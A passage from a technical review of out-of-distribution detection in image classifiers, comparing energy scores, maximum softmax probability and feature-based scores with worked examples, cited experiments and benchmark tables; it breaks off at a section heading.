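Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how the lengths of feature vectors change during training. In open-set recognition, researchers train a network on some classes of a dataset and use the remaining classes as OOD inputs. Because all the images come from the same dataset, differences in camera or style give the detector little help. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on six CIFAR-10 classes and held out the other four. The feature vectors of all test images had similar lengths at the start of training, but those of the known classes then grew much more than those of the held-out classes.

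The loss explains why feature vectors grow longer for known classes. If a vector already points towards the correct label, lengthening it widens the gap between that label's logit and the others, which lowers the loss. If the prediction is uncertain or wrong, lengthening the vector can also raise the wrong logits, and shortening it lowers the loss. Hard training images therefore tend to stay near the origin. Vaze and colleagues suggest that images of new classes have short feature vectors for the same reason that hard images do. This is a conjecture, because training doesn't include images of new classes, but it fits the measured lengths. The length of the feature vector was also a good OOD score by itself.

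The practical gain from keeping this information can be small. In a test with 20 known and 180 held-out classes of small photographs, Vaze and colleagues replaced the MSP with the largest logit in the same network, and the AUROC rose from 68.9% to 69.6%.

### Which features are missing

Length is a crude summary of the feature vector, so Dietterich and Guyer looked at individual features. In their network for six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes averaged about ten activations above 1, compared with about six for images of the four held-out classes. They then asked whether the missing activations came from the object or the background.

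For this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses. In photographs of the known kinds, they heavily blurred the object and left the background sharp. A feature whose activation fell after blurring responded to the presence of something on the object, and one whose activation rose responded to an absence. Each logit is a sum of terms w_kj h_j, one per feature, so they could also calculate how much each feature contributed to an OOD image's high energy.

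In the OOD image with the highest energy, presence features with positive weights contributed 6.23 less to the logit than in an average ID image of the predicted class. Absence features with negative weights lowered the logit by another 1.11, and the remaining object features lowered it by 0.18. Across all 857 OOD images, presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the OOD images with the lowest energy, these features were more active than in an average ID image.

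Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since a logit can only be low if positive terms are missing or negative terms are large. In the experiment, the cause was nearly always missing positive terms, and new objects rarely activated features that count against a class. But the detector was weak, with an AUROC of 67%, and the blurring left the outline of each object visible.

If the score depends on learned features, a network with richer features should be a better detector. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten known and ten held-out classes. Adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. This supports their view, although the second network was also trained on nine times as many images, which alone may have helped.

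### When OOD images have the longer vectors

*T2FNorm* (2023) and several other papers describe short feature vectors as a general sign of OOD inputs. *T2FNorm* explains this as Dietterich and Guyer do. An active ReLU unit indicates a learned feature, so an input with fewer learned features activates fewer units and has a shorter vector. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a related pattern in which the feature vectors of OOD inputs gather near a single point.

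This rule often fails for large networks trained on ImageNet. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that images from NINCO, a set built to contain no ImageNet classes, tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. *SmoothOperator* (2026) also describes longer vectors for unknown inputs in large-scale models. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) see no consistent pattern.

An OOD image with a longer vector can have higher energy only if it is less well aligned with every class. For example, if its vector is 20% longer than that of an ID image with a cosine of 0.9, its cosine has to be below 0.75.

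If length is misleading, removing it should help. PostMax, which Rabinowitz and colleagues include in their comparison, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, leaving mainly the angle. Their performance score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well a method labels ID images and how well it rejects OOD images. On NINCO, with the older network ResNet-50, PostMax scored 0.624 and the largest logit 0.625. With the newer Hiera-H, PostMax scored 0.784 and the largest logit 0.706. So the length of the feature vector can make the minimum energy a worse detector, and the familiarity view holds up better as a claim about which features are active than as a claim about length.

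### What neural collapse implies for the energy

Late in training, many classifiers approach a state called neural collapse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describes four parts of it. The feature vectors of each class gather at the class mean, the class means spread out symmetrically, each label's weight vector lines up with its class mean, and the classifier assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearest to the input's feature vector.

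In an ideal case, the collapse is complete, the average feature vector and all the constants are zero, and the weight vectors have equal lengths. Every ID image then has a cosine of 1 with its own label's weights. No OOD image can have a higher cosine, so an OOD image can have lower energy than the ID images only if its feature vector is longer.

The minimum energy also cannot rise above zero in this arrangement. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the logits of any input do too, and the largest logit cannot be negative. The minimum energy reaches zero only if every logit is zero, so an input gets the most OOD score possible when it activates nothing that the classifier uses. Weight decay pushes the weight vectors of real networks towards summing to zero, and Dietterich and Guyer report that each feature's weights summed to almost zero over the labels in their network.

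Some measurements suggest that OOD inputs move towards this limit. *NECO* (2023) reports that the average OOD feature vector becomes closer to perpendicular to each ID class mean as training goes on. But the average can be perpendicular to a class mean even if many individual feature vectors are not, because those pointing towards the class mean and those pointing away from it cancel out. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that neural collapse makes feature lengths consistent across ID classes, which should make a single threshold fairer to all of them.

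*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that an extra loss term that forces ID features into compact clusters harms OOD detection, so more collapse is not always better. The ideal case determines where ID features end up but constrains OOD features very little. Training that pulls the features of all dogs together may also pull in the features of wolves.

### Shared features and hidden features

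If energy measures familiar features, the detector should miss OOD inputs that share many features with a known class. Vaze and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds and aircraft. They sorted the held-out classes by how many labelled attributes, such as bill shape or breast colour, each shared with the training classes. For birds, the AUROC of the largest logit fell from 88.3% on the less similar classes to 79.3% on the more similar ones. For aircraft it fell from 90.7% to 82.3%, and for ImageNet, where they measured similarity by distance in the tree of categories, it fell from 78.7% to 72.8%. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar training class.

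An OOD input may need to share only a few features with the training data to get low energy. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits logits into one term per weight and finds that a few weights dominate. In a CIFAR-10 network, an OOD image that activated the dominant features for "airplane" could get a high airplane logit without resembling an airplane in other ways.

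The opposite error should occur when an ID object is partly hidden, small or blurred. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred images of known objects with sharp images of new ones, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing. They also expect the detector to fail when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object, because the familiar object is enough to produce a large logit. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately.

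### Changes that leave every logit the same

The view also predicts that a new feature will have no effect on the score if the classifier never learned to use it. We can prove one version of this from the last layer alone. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors, and let d be a change in the feature vector with Wd = 0. Then

W(h + d) + b = Wh + b

If a change to the features lies in the null space of W, every logit stays the same, and so do the minimum energy, the free energy and the MSP. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that a null space must exist whenever a network has more features than labels. Their network has 128 features, so the null space has 118 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 28 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

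Take a classifier with three features, two labels and no constants. Its weight vectors are (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1).

| | Feature vector | Logits | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | (3, 1, 4) | 9 and 3 | −9 |
| Change d | (3, 3, −3) | 0 and 0 | |
| OOD image | (6, 4, 1) | 9 and 3 | −9 |

The OOD image's feature vector is 43% longer than the ID image's and differs from it in every component. Its cosine with the first weight vector drops from 0.72 to 0.50, which exactly cancels the extra length.

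Directions close to the null space cause a milder version of the same problem. Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that the smallest singular value of W determines the minimum change in the logits from a step of a given length perpendicular to the null space. In this example, such a step of length 1 changes the pair of logits by 1.73 in the weakest direction and by 3 in the strongest. To address the problem, they change the network's last layers and how it is trained.

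This proves that blind spots exist, but not that real OOD images fall into them. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, provide evidence that many do. They trained networks on eight collections that each contain one kind of image, such as microscope slides of tissue, satellite photographs or pictures of food. The general look shared by all the classes in a collection doesn't help to tell them apart, so the network can minimize the loss without representing it.

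Yang and colleagues divided each feature vector into a part along the main directions in which the ID features vary and a remainder, which should barely affect the logits. The remainder was larger on average for OOD images than for ID images in 38 of 40 runs. The energy uses little of this information. They compared the energy with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class mean and takes every direction into account.

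| Score | AUROC, images of another kind | AUROC, held-out classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 81.74% | 72.88% |
| Mahalanobis distance, same network | 91.21% | 72.35% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features from DINOv2 | 99.63% | 62.31% |

The distance detected images of another kind, such as a satellite photograph given to a tissue classifier, much better than the energy of the same network did. The two were equally good at detecting new classes of the same kind of image.

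DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision network that learned from varied images without class labels. Its near-perfect result on images of another kind suggests that the trained classifiers had lost some relevant information before the last layer, so no score computed from their feature vectors could recover it. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limit to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

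An unusual feature can also have little effect on a label's logit when its weight is small but not zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues found many such weights for one ImageNet class in Hiera-H. The average logit was 8.96 for known images of the class and 8.14 for the NINCO images that the network assigned to it most confidently. These averages are close partly because the comparison used the most confident mistakes. But a score that also compares the whole feature vector with the class average separated the same images much more clearly, at 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the NINCO images.

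*Energy-Aware NECO* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) combines the free energy with a score that measures how much of the feature vector lies along the main ID directions. In detecting unknown objects in road scenes, the free energy alone reached an AUROC of 81.7%, the feature score alone reached 82.8%, and the two together reached 85.4%.

### Where familiarity and density lead to different predictions

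The two views give the same predictions for most easy cases. A clear photograph of a common dog breed, for example, is both probable under an animal classifier's training distribution and full of familiar features. Both views also imply that a new class very similar to a known one will be hard to detect, so the results on birds and aircraft don't favour either. The predictions differ for inputs that are rare but easy to recognise, or common but hard to recognise.

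| Input to a classifier of animals | If energy follows density | If energy follows familiar features |
|---|---|---|
| A very rare breed of dog, clearly visible | High energy | Low energy |
| A dog half hidden behind a sofa, a common scene in the training data | Low energy | High energy |
| A dog photographed with an unusual camera effect that the features do not register | Higher energy than without the effect | Same energy as without the effect |

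The results of Yang and colleagues support the familiarity view in the last row. A satellite photograph is extremely improbable in a collection of tissue slides, yet the energy detected such images less well than a distance computed from the same features. The blurring experiment is weaker evidence for the second row than it first appears, because heavily blurred objects in sharp surroundings are rare in ordinary photographs, so the density view also predicts high energy for them. A better test would use obstructions that are common in the training data. The pair of CIFAR-100 images from Akhavan Attar and colleagues comes closer, since both were ordinary test images and the one the network got wrong had much higher energy.

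For the first row, *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes a case where a perfect picture of a cat can have an unusually long feature vector. A model of feature density may then flag the picture as OOD because so few training images have vectors that long. The same extra length lowers the picture's energy, which makes it look more in-distribution, provided that the vector still points towards "cat".

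Dietterich and Guyer used this difference to make a prediction. The Mahalanobis distance comes from a Gaussian model of feature density and gives weight to features that are irrelevant to a particular class, so they expected the largest logit to detect new classes better. It did in all five of their tests. Its AUROC was 88.3% on CIFAR-10, against 59.7% for the distance, and 81.8% against 63.5% on the easier of two ImageNet tests. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores did about equally well on new classes, but that the distance did much better on new kinds of image. A Gaussian fitted to features only roughly estimates their density, and neither comparison measures the density of the images themselves. But if the energy were just another estimate of feature density, it would be hard to explain why it does so much better than the distance in one setting and so much worse in the other.

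## The view that classifier scores answer the wrong question

The familiarity view explains why the minimum energy often detects OOD inputs, but it gives no reason to expect this in general, because features that separate the trained classes from each other don't necessarily separate them from everything else. For example, a dog is easy to distinguish from cars and trucks, but a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may never have learned to do so. Li and colleagues conclude that scores from a classifier trained only to separate its classes are unsuited to OOD detection, and that a better formula for the score would not solve the problem, though they don't think the task itself is hopeless.

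### What the scores measure instead

Li and colleagues divide the usual scores into two families. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's feature vector is from those of the training data. Logit-based scores, such as the MSP, measure how uncertain the network is about the label. They place the minimum energy in the logit-based family and test it under the name "Max Logit".

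An input from the training distribution can have unusual features or be hard to label, and an input from another distribution can have ordinary features and an obvious (but wrong) label. For example, a classifier might have the labels cat, dog and truck, and one feature each for cat faces, dog faces and wheels. Each feature adds twice its activation to its own label's logit and subtracts its activation from the other two.

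| Input | Activations (cat face, dog face, wheels) | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat (ID) | (4, 0, 0) | (8, −4, −4) | −8 |
| A cat next to a dog (ID) | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, −6) | −3 |
| A wheelchair (OOD) | (0, 0, 3.5) | (−3.5, −3.5, 7) | −7 |

With a threshold of −5, the detector flags the cat and dog and accepts the wheelchair, so it gets both wrong. No threshold gets both right, because the wheelchair has the lower energy.

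The minimum energy is less sensitive to ambiguity when there are many labels. Suppose the average logit is zero, m of the K labels fit an image equally well with probability p each, and every other label has probability 0.0001. Then

E_min = −(1 − m/K) log(p / 0.0001)

With ten labels, the minimum energy is −8.3 if one label fits the image, −6.8 if two fit and −3.8 if five fit. With a thousand labels, the values are −9.1, −8.4 and −7.5. In both cases, the MSP falls by about 80% when the number of fitting labels rises from one to five. The objection that logit-based scores confuse ambiguous images with OOD images therefore applies more to the MSP than to the minimum energy, at least in large classifiers.

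### Experiments on ambiguous and confidently mislabeled images

For many of their tests, Li and colleagues used an OOD set that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) introduced in *ImageNet-OOD*. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, all drawn from the larger collection that also supplied ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the images differ from ImageNet's in content but very little in style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed classes that people could easily confuse with an ImageNet class, such as violas, which look like violins.

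To study ambiguity, Li and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several correct labels. Logit-based scores showed more uncertainty on these than on other ImageNet photographs, and separated the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They also found OOD images that networks label with confidence. On the "striped" images in the Textures dataset, all the logit-based scores they tried did about as badly as guessing. ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so the networks may well have learned stripes as a feature. In a smaller test, they trained a network on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 and gave it pictures of dogs. It labeled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks. They measured confidence by the MSP, but with two labels and a constant average logit, the minimum energy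 ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP.

Their broadest test covered three OOD sets and 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet. Averaged over all of these, the minimum energy had an FPR95 above 60%. The following results are for ResNet-50.

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, minimum energy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| iNaturalist | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |

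The choice of formula matters more on Textures than you would expect from their argument: the average FPR95 over the 14 networks was 60% for the MSP and 49% for the minimum energy. The choice had no such effect for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD, where there is little difference in style to exploit.

One of their results on text is less convincing. They tested the minimum energy on BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was 95.0%, the same as for an uninformative score. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so under the definition that most image benchmarks use, these pairs are ID and the detector should accept them. The FPR95 of 88.4% on QNLI, a question-answering dataset with a different task, is stronger evidence of failure.

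### Errors that no score can remove

If the network gives ID and OOD images the same feature vectors, no score computed from those vectors can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It labeled 95% of test images correctly, but its feature vectors for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

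To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both ID and OOD images from ImageNet tests. They call it the Oracle, because a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from. Even the Oracle confused some ID and OOD images. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 100% irreducible error, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. The minimum energy itself is not linear in the features, because the label with the lowest energy changes from input to input.

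A second source of error is the choice of features. For the Mahalanobis distance, Li and colleagues kept only 32 to 256 directions of the feature space, choosing the number that worked best on the OOD set being tested. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Nobody can therefore choose the best directions without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

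### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks and more varied training data help, because they produce more features that might distinguish an OOD input, but find that the gains are slow. The largest network they tested, ViT-G/14, learned from 142 million images with the DINOv2 method. With this network's features, the Oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and all six ordinary scores, including the minimum energy, did worse. Networks that had trained on the larger ImageNet collection before specialising did much better, but that collection contains the ImageNet-OOD classes, so those classes were not new to them.

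Hybrid scores combine features and logits because each may detect inputs that the other misses. Li and colleagues added the MSP to the Mahalanobis distance and also tested ViM, an established hybrid. Both improved detection on Textures for many networks, but neither gave a consistent gain on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Neither part of a hybrid score detects an out-of-distribution image that has both familiar features and a confident label.

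Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training data and trains the network to give uncertain predictions on them. In a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the added images. It also reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered or differently sourced images of the trained classes. For users who want a classifier to handle such images, the loss in accuracy would outweigh the improved detection.

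Adding an "anything else" label, which seems a more direct solution, can still miss OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It classified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

Other methods train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights, and treat disagreement about an input as a sign that it is OOD. But with unlimited ID data, the plausible weights would converge and the disagreement would vanish, even though OOD inputs would still exist.

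### Why even the exact density would not be enough

Generative models estimate p(x) directly, but Li and colleagues report that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on Textures. They also argue that even an accurate estimate of p(x) would not be enough, because the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator.

In their one-dimensional example, ID values follow a Gaussian distribution centred at 0, OOD values follow one centred at 2, and both have variance 1. A detector that uses the exact ID density flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. But large negative values are far more likely to be ID than OOD, so flagging only large positive values raises the AUROC to 92.1%. This weakens the density view further, because even if the energy matched the ID density perfectly, it would not be the best score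 for a particular kind of OOD input.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) therefore argues for a likelihood ratio that uses a second distribution to represent OOD data. Choosing that distribution requires a guess about what the OOD data will look like, and the quality of the detector depends on that guess. When no guess is possible, p(x) may still be a sensible default.

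### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove limits that apply to every method that learns from ID data alone, not just to classifiers. Let α be the share of OOD inputs in use, R_in(h) the error of a detection rule h on ID inputs, and R_out(h) its error on OOD inputs. The overall error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

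They call OOD detection learnable if some training procedure gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that any rule of the chosen type can reach as the ID data grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. If every pair of distributions is allowed, OOD detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the available rules all make the same ID-OOD decisions.

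One reason is that the distributions overlap. If a certain kind of image makes up 1% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, the best rule is to accept such images when fewer than 1 in 21 of all inputs are OOD, and to flag them otherwise. The ID training data contains no information about that proportion, so collecting more of it can't determine whether to accept or flag these images.

Forbidding overlap does not solve the problem. A kind of image missing from 10,000 training photographs could be a rare ID image or an OOD image. The training photographs can be the same in both cases, so a detector trained on them must make the same decision. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for broad families of rules, including those based on ordinary neural networks with unrestricted numerical inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri extend this to all possible rules in *A Closer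 Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), even when the amount of data needed is allowed to differ from one pair of distributions to the next.

For detectors that use the MSP or the free energy, Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. Digital images meet this condition. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^1888 possible images. But the theorem does not specify how much training data is enough, so it offers little practical reassurance. It also does not treat the minimum energy separately.

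Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable under stronger assumptions, namely that either a fixed minimum distance separates ID from OOD inputs, or the two do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that existing detectors may do well because benchmark data has properties like these. But a minimum distance between images does not guarantee a difference in energy, because a network can map very different images to the same logits.

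The theorems of Fang and colleagues show that every detector needs some assumption about OOD inputs, whereas Li and colleagues argue that classifier scores rely on a particularly poor one, namely that OOD inputs will be hard to label or have unusual features.

### Which inputs a detector should flag

Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey, describes detecting new classes as the mainstream goal. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) argues that this is the only well-motivated goal, because a good classifier should cope with changes that don't affect the label. Li and colleagues would also rather have classifiers handle noisy images, or images from another hospital, than have detectors merely flag them. They object that classifier scores are unreliable for new classes too.

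*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should flag the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they are out of distribution. Doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect detector of the change in brightness would have rejected about four correct answers for every error it caught, and accepted all the errors on the original images.

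Under this goal, part of Li and colleagues' objection no longer applies. If an ambiguous ID image has high energy and the classifier mislabels it, flagging it is now correct. Akhavan Attar and colleagues' finding that misclassified images tend to have higher energy suggests the score is somewhat useful for this purpose. But labeling a wheelchair "truck" is an error under either goal, and the minimum energy still misses it.

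The MSP may also be better for catching errors, because it falls when two labels nearly tie, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. Such ties don't affect the minimum energy. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores, including the minimum energy, on 13 kinds of network. They conclude that newer scores had improved on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more of the ID images that the network misclassified, not by detecting more OOD images. Accepting those images helps when looking for new classes but is harmful when trying to catch errors.

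In independent work that did not set out to test Li and colleagues' argument, Balachandran (2026), *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap between the Oracle and real detectors. One document test had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The supposed OOD class had been in the training data, and removing it and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%, so some apparent failures come from faulty tests. But across 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran studied distance-based detectors and responses to disturbances inside the network, so the results bear on the general argument, not on the minimum energy in particular.

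A score can also be useful even if it answers the wrong question. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a 2025 position paper, proposes using detectors to catch subtle changes in the data that reduce accuracy. In a case study of software that outlines polyps in medical images, it estimates that this would cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. The estimate depends on the costs of missed polyps and false alarms, and it concerns OOD detectors in general. But it shows why a detector with an irreducible error rate can still be useful. Even a detector that misses half of all OOD inputs can save money if the errors it prevents are expensive and its false alarms are cheap.

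## Does it matter whether the minimum or a sum over labels is used?

The minimum energy depends only on the largest logit, while the free energy depends on all of them. The two scores are nearly equal when one label dominates. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gives one label a logit of 10 and the rest a logit of 0. In the sum inside the free energy, the top label contributes e^10, or about 22,000, and the other 999 labels together contribute 999. If all the logits are 5 instead, each label contributes about 148 and together they contribute about 148,000, so the two scores differ much more.

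| Logits | Largest logit | Minimum energy | Free energy (T = 1) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10, 999 at 0 | 10 | −10 | −10.04 | 0.957 |
| All 1,000 at 5 | 5 | −5 | −11.91 | 0.001 |
| 100 at 6, 900 at −0.67 | 6 | −6 | −10.62 | 0.010 |

The free energy ranks the input with 1,000 equal logits as more ID than the input with one clearly largest logit, even though the classifier favours no label for the equal-logit input. The minimum energy and the MSP rank the two inputs in the opposite order.

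Logits that all equal 5 are unlikely in practice, because ordinary training with weight decay tends to keep the average logit close to the same value for every input. If that average is zero, equal logits must all be zero. The free energy is then −6.91, its highest possible value for that average, and both energies give the input their strongest OOD rating. The scores can still disagree when the average is zero, as they do for the input with 100 logits of 6. A blurred photograph of a dog might produce such logits in a classifier with 100 dog breeds, and the free energy would correctly rate it as ID. But an animal from none of the trained classes might also vaguely resemble 100 of them, and the minimum energy would then be the better score.

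Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, explain the difference by separating the largest logit from the rest. Call the largest logit a, and let r be the log of the sum of exp(f_j) over all the other labels. At T = 1,

E_min = −a

F = −log(e^a + e^r)

MSP = 1 / (1 + e^(r − a))

When a is fixed, a higher r makes an input look more ID under the free energy and more OOD under the MSP, but does not change the minimum energy. So the best score depends on whether r tends to be higher for ID or for OOD inputs.

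### The case for the largest logit

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit because the maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags ordinary photographs as out-of-distribution when similar classes split the probability between them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the softmax discards the absolute size of the logits, which matters when comparing images.

Both arguments are reasons to avoid the softmax, but neither is a reason to prefer the minimum energy to the free energy. If two similar classes both have logits of 9 and the others are negligible, the minimum energy is −9 and the free energy is −9.69, so the tie doesn't make the input look more out-of-distribution under either score. Dropping the softmax doesn't always help, either. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues report that MaxLogit raised AUROC on textures from 80% to 87% but lowered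 it from 89% to 79% on noise whose pixels take one of two values at random.

The argument is stronger for photographs that can have several correct labels at once. A softmax makes the probabilities of all labels sum to one, so a person and a bicycle in the same picture lower each other's probability. On MS-COCO, a dataset of such photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 90.3% with the largest logit. Applying a softmax and using the MSP instead lowered it by 19.6 percentage points. The networks in this experiment give each label its own yes-or-no probability. Adding a constant to all the logits therefore changes the loss, so training constrains their overall level, unlike in an ordinary classifier.

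### Averages on four benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 is useful for comparing the three scores because Zhang and colleagues computed them all from the same networks. The table gives average AUROCs in percent, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-1K is the usual version with 1,000.

| ID data and OOD group | MSP | Free energy | Minimum energy |
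|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 87.52 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 91.10 ± 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 81.05 ± 0.07 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 82.90 ± 0.04 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 91.11 ± 0.19 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 76.46 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 89.57 |

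The minimum energy's lead of 0.40 points on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200 is the only gap between the two energies that clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Its leads of 0.14 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.25 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 are only slightly larger than the standard deviations, and the differences on CIFAR-10 are well within the standard deviations. The standard deviations may overstate the uncertainty about these gaps, since a training run that is good for one energy is probably good for the other.

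The ImageNet-1K results come from a single pretrained network, so they have no standard deviations. If they vary about as much as the ImageNet-200 results, the minimum energy's lead of 0.57 points on near-OOD images is probably real, but its lead of 0.10 points on far-OOD images could easily be chance.

On near-OOD images, the minimum energy's advantage over the free energy grows with the number of labels, from −0.06 points with 10 labels to 0.14 with 100, 0.40 with 200 and 0.57 with 1,000. We would expect this if the small terms in the free energy add mostly noise, because more labels mean more such terms. But the benchmarks also differ in their images, and the ImageNet-1K network is larger than the others, so the number of labels may not be the cause.

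Dropping the softmax often matters more than which of the two energies is used. Both energies beat the MSP by more than four points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-100, the free energy's far-OOD AUROC was 79.77%, against 77.76% for the MSP. But the MSP beat both energies by clear margins on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, even though 200 labels should already be enough for split probabilities to hurt the MSP.

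### The better score changes with the network

The differences between scores can be much larger than benchmark averages from one type of network show. Shijo and colleagues compared the three scores on classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaging over six OOD sets. Their FPR95 results for three of the networks are below (lower is better).

| Network | MSP | Free energy | Minimum energy |
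|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 86.06% | 80.26% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 64.33% | 66.39% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 48.67% | 47.94% |

Each score is best for one of the networks. The minimum energy is never worst, which makes sense because it doesn't use r and so doesn't depend on its direction. Over all six networks tested, the minimum energy had the lowest average FPR95, at 54.51%, compared with 56.40% for the free energy and 58.30% for the MSP. But the MSP had the highest average AUROC, at 82.12%, followed by the minimum energy at 81.89% and the free energy at 80.66%.

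*TriScore* shows how large the gap between the energies can become. On the same OOD sets as OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, the average of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for ViT-B/16 was 75.92% with the minimum energy but only 70.70% with the free energy. The MSP did better than either, at 79.78%. For RegNet, the free energy was slightly ahead of the minimum energy, at 92.09% against 91.86%, and the MSP was well behind at 87.13%. The other logits therefore seem to carry useful information in both networks, but larger values suggest an OOD input in ViT-B/16 and an in-distribution input in RegNet.

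Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and compared how well the logits at different ranks separated ImageNet from iNaturalist. In a network called Eva, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated the two datasets about as well as the largest did, while the datasets' values for the second and 350th largest overlapped heavily. In ResNet-50d, the 350th largest was also useful. So even labels to which the classifier gives a very low probability can help with detection, but the useful ranks differ between networks.

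Their method, ATLI, chooses the ranks for each network separately. It makes stand-ins for OOD inputs by blending pairs of training images from different classes and sampling unusual feature vectors. It then keeps the 10% of ranks that best separate training images from these stand-ins. ATLI puts the logits on a common scale, then adds the largest logit to the average of the logits at the chosen ranks to get the score. A logit gets a minus sign in the average if it tends to be higher for the stand-ins than for training images.

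Averaged over the six networks, ATLI reduced FPR95 from the minimum energy's 54.51% to 47.78% and raised AUROC from 81.89% to 86.86%. This gain is much larger than that from switching between the standard scores, but it depends on the stand-ins. When these were only the unusual feature vectors, ATLI's AUROC for ResNet-50d was 51.43%, little better than guessing. Choosing the ranks separately for each network may also be less important than it seems, because using ranks 10 to 80 for every network gave an average AUROC of 86.75%. However, Shijo and colleagues picked that range after seeing how the ranks performed on real OOD images, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

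### Using the gap between logits

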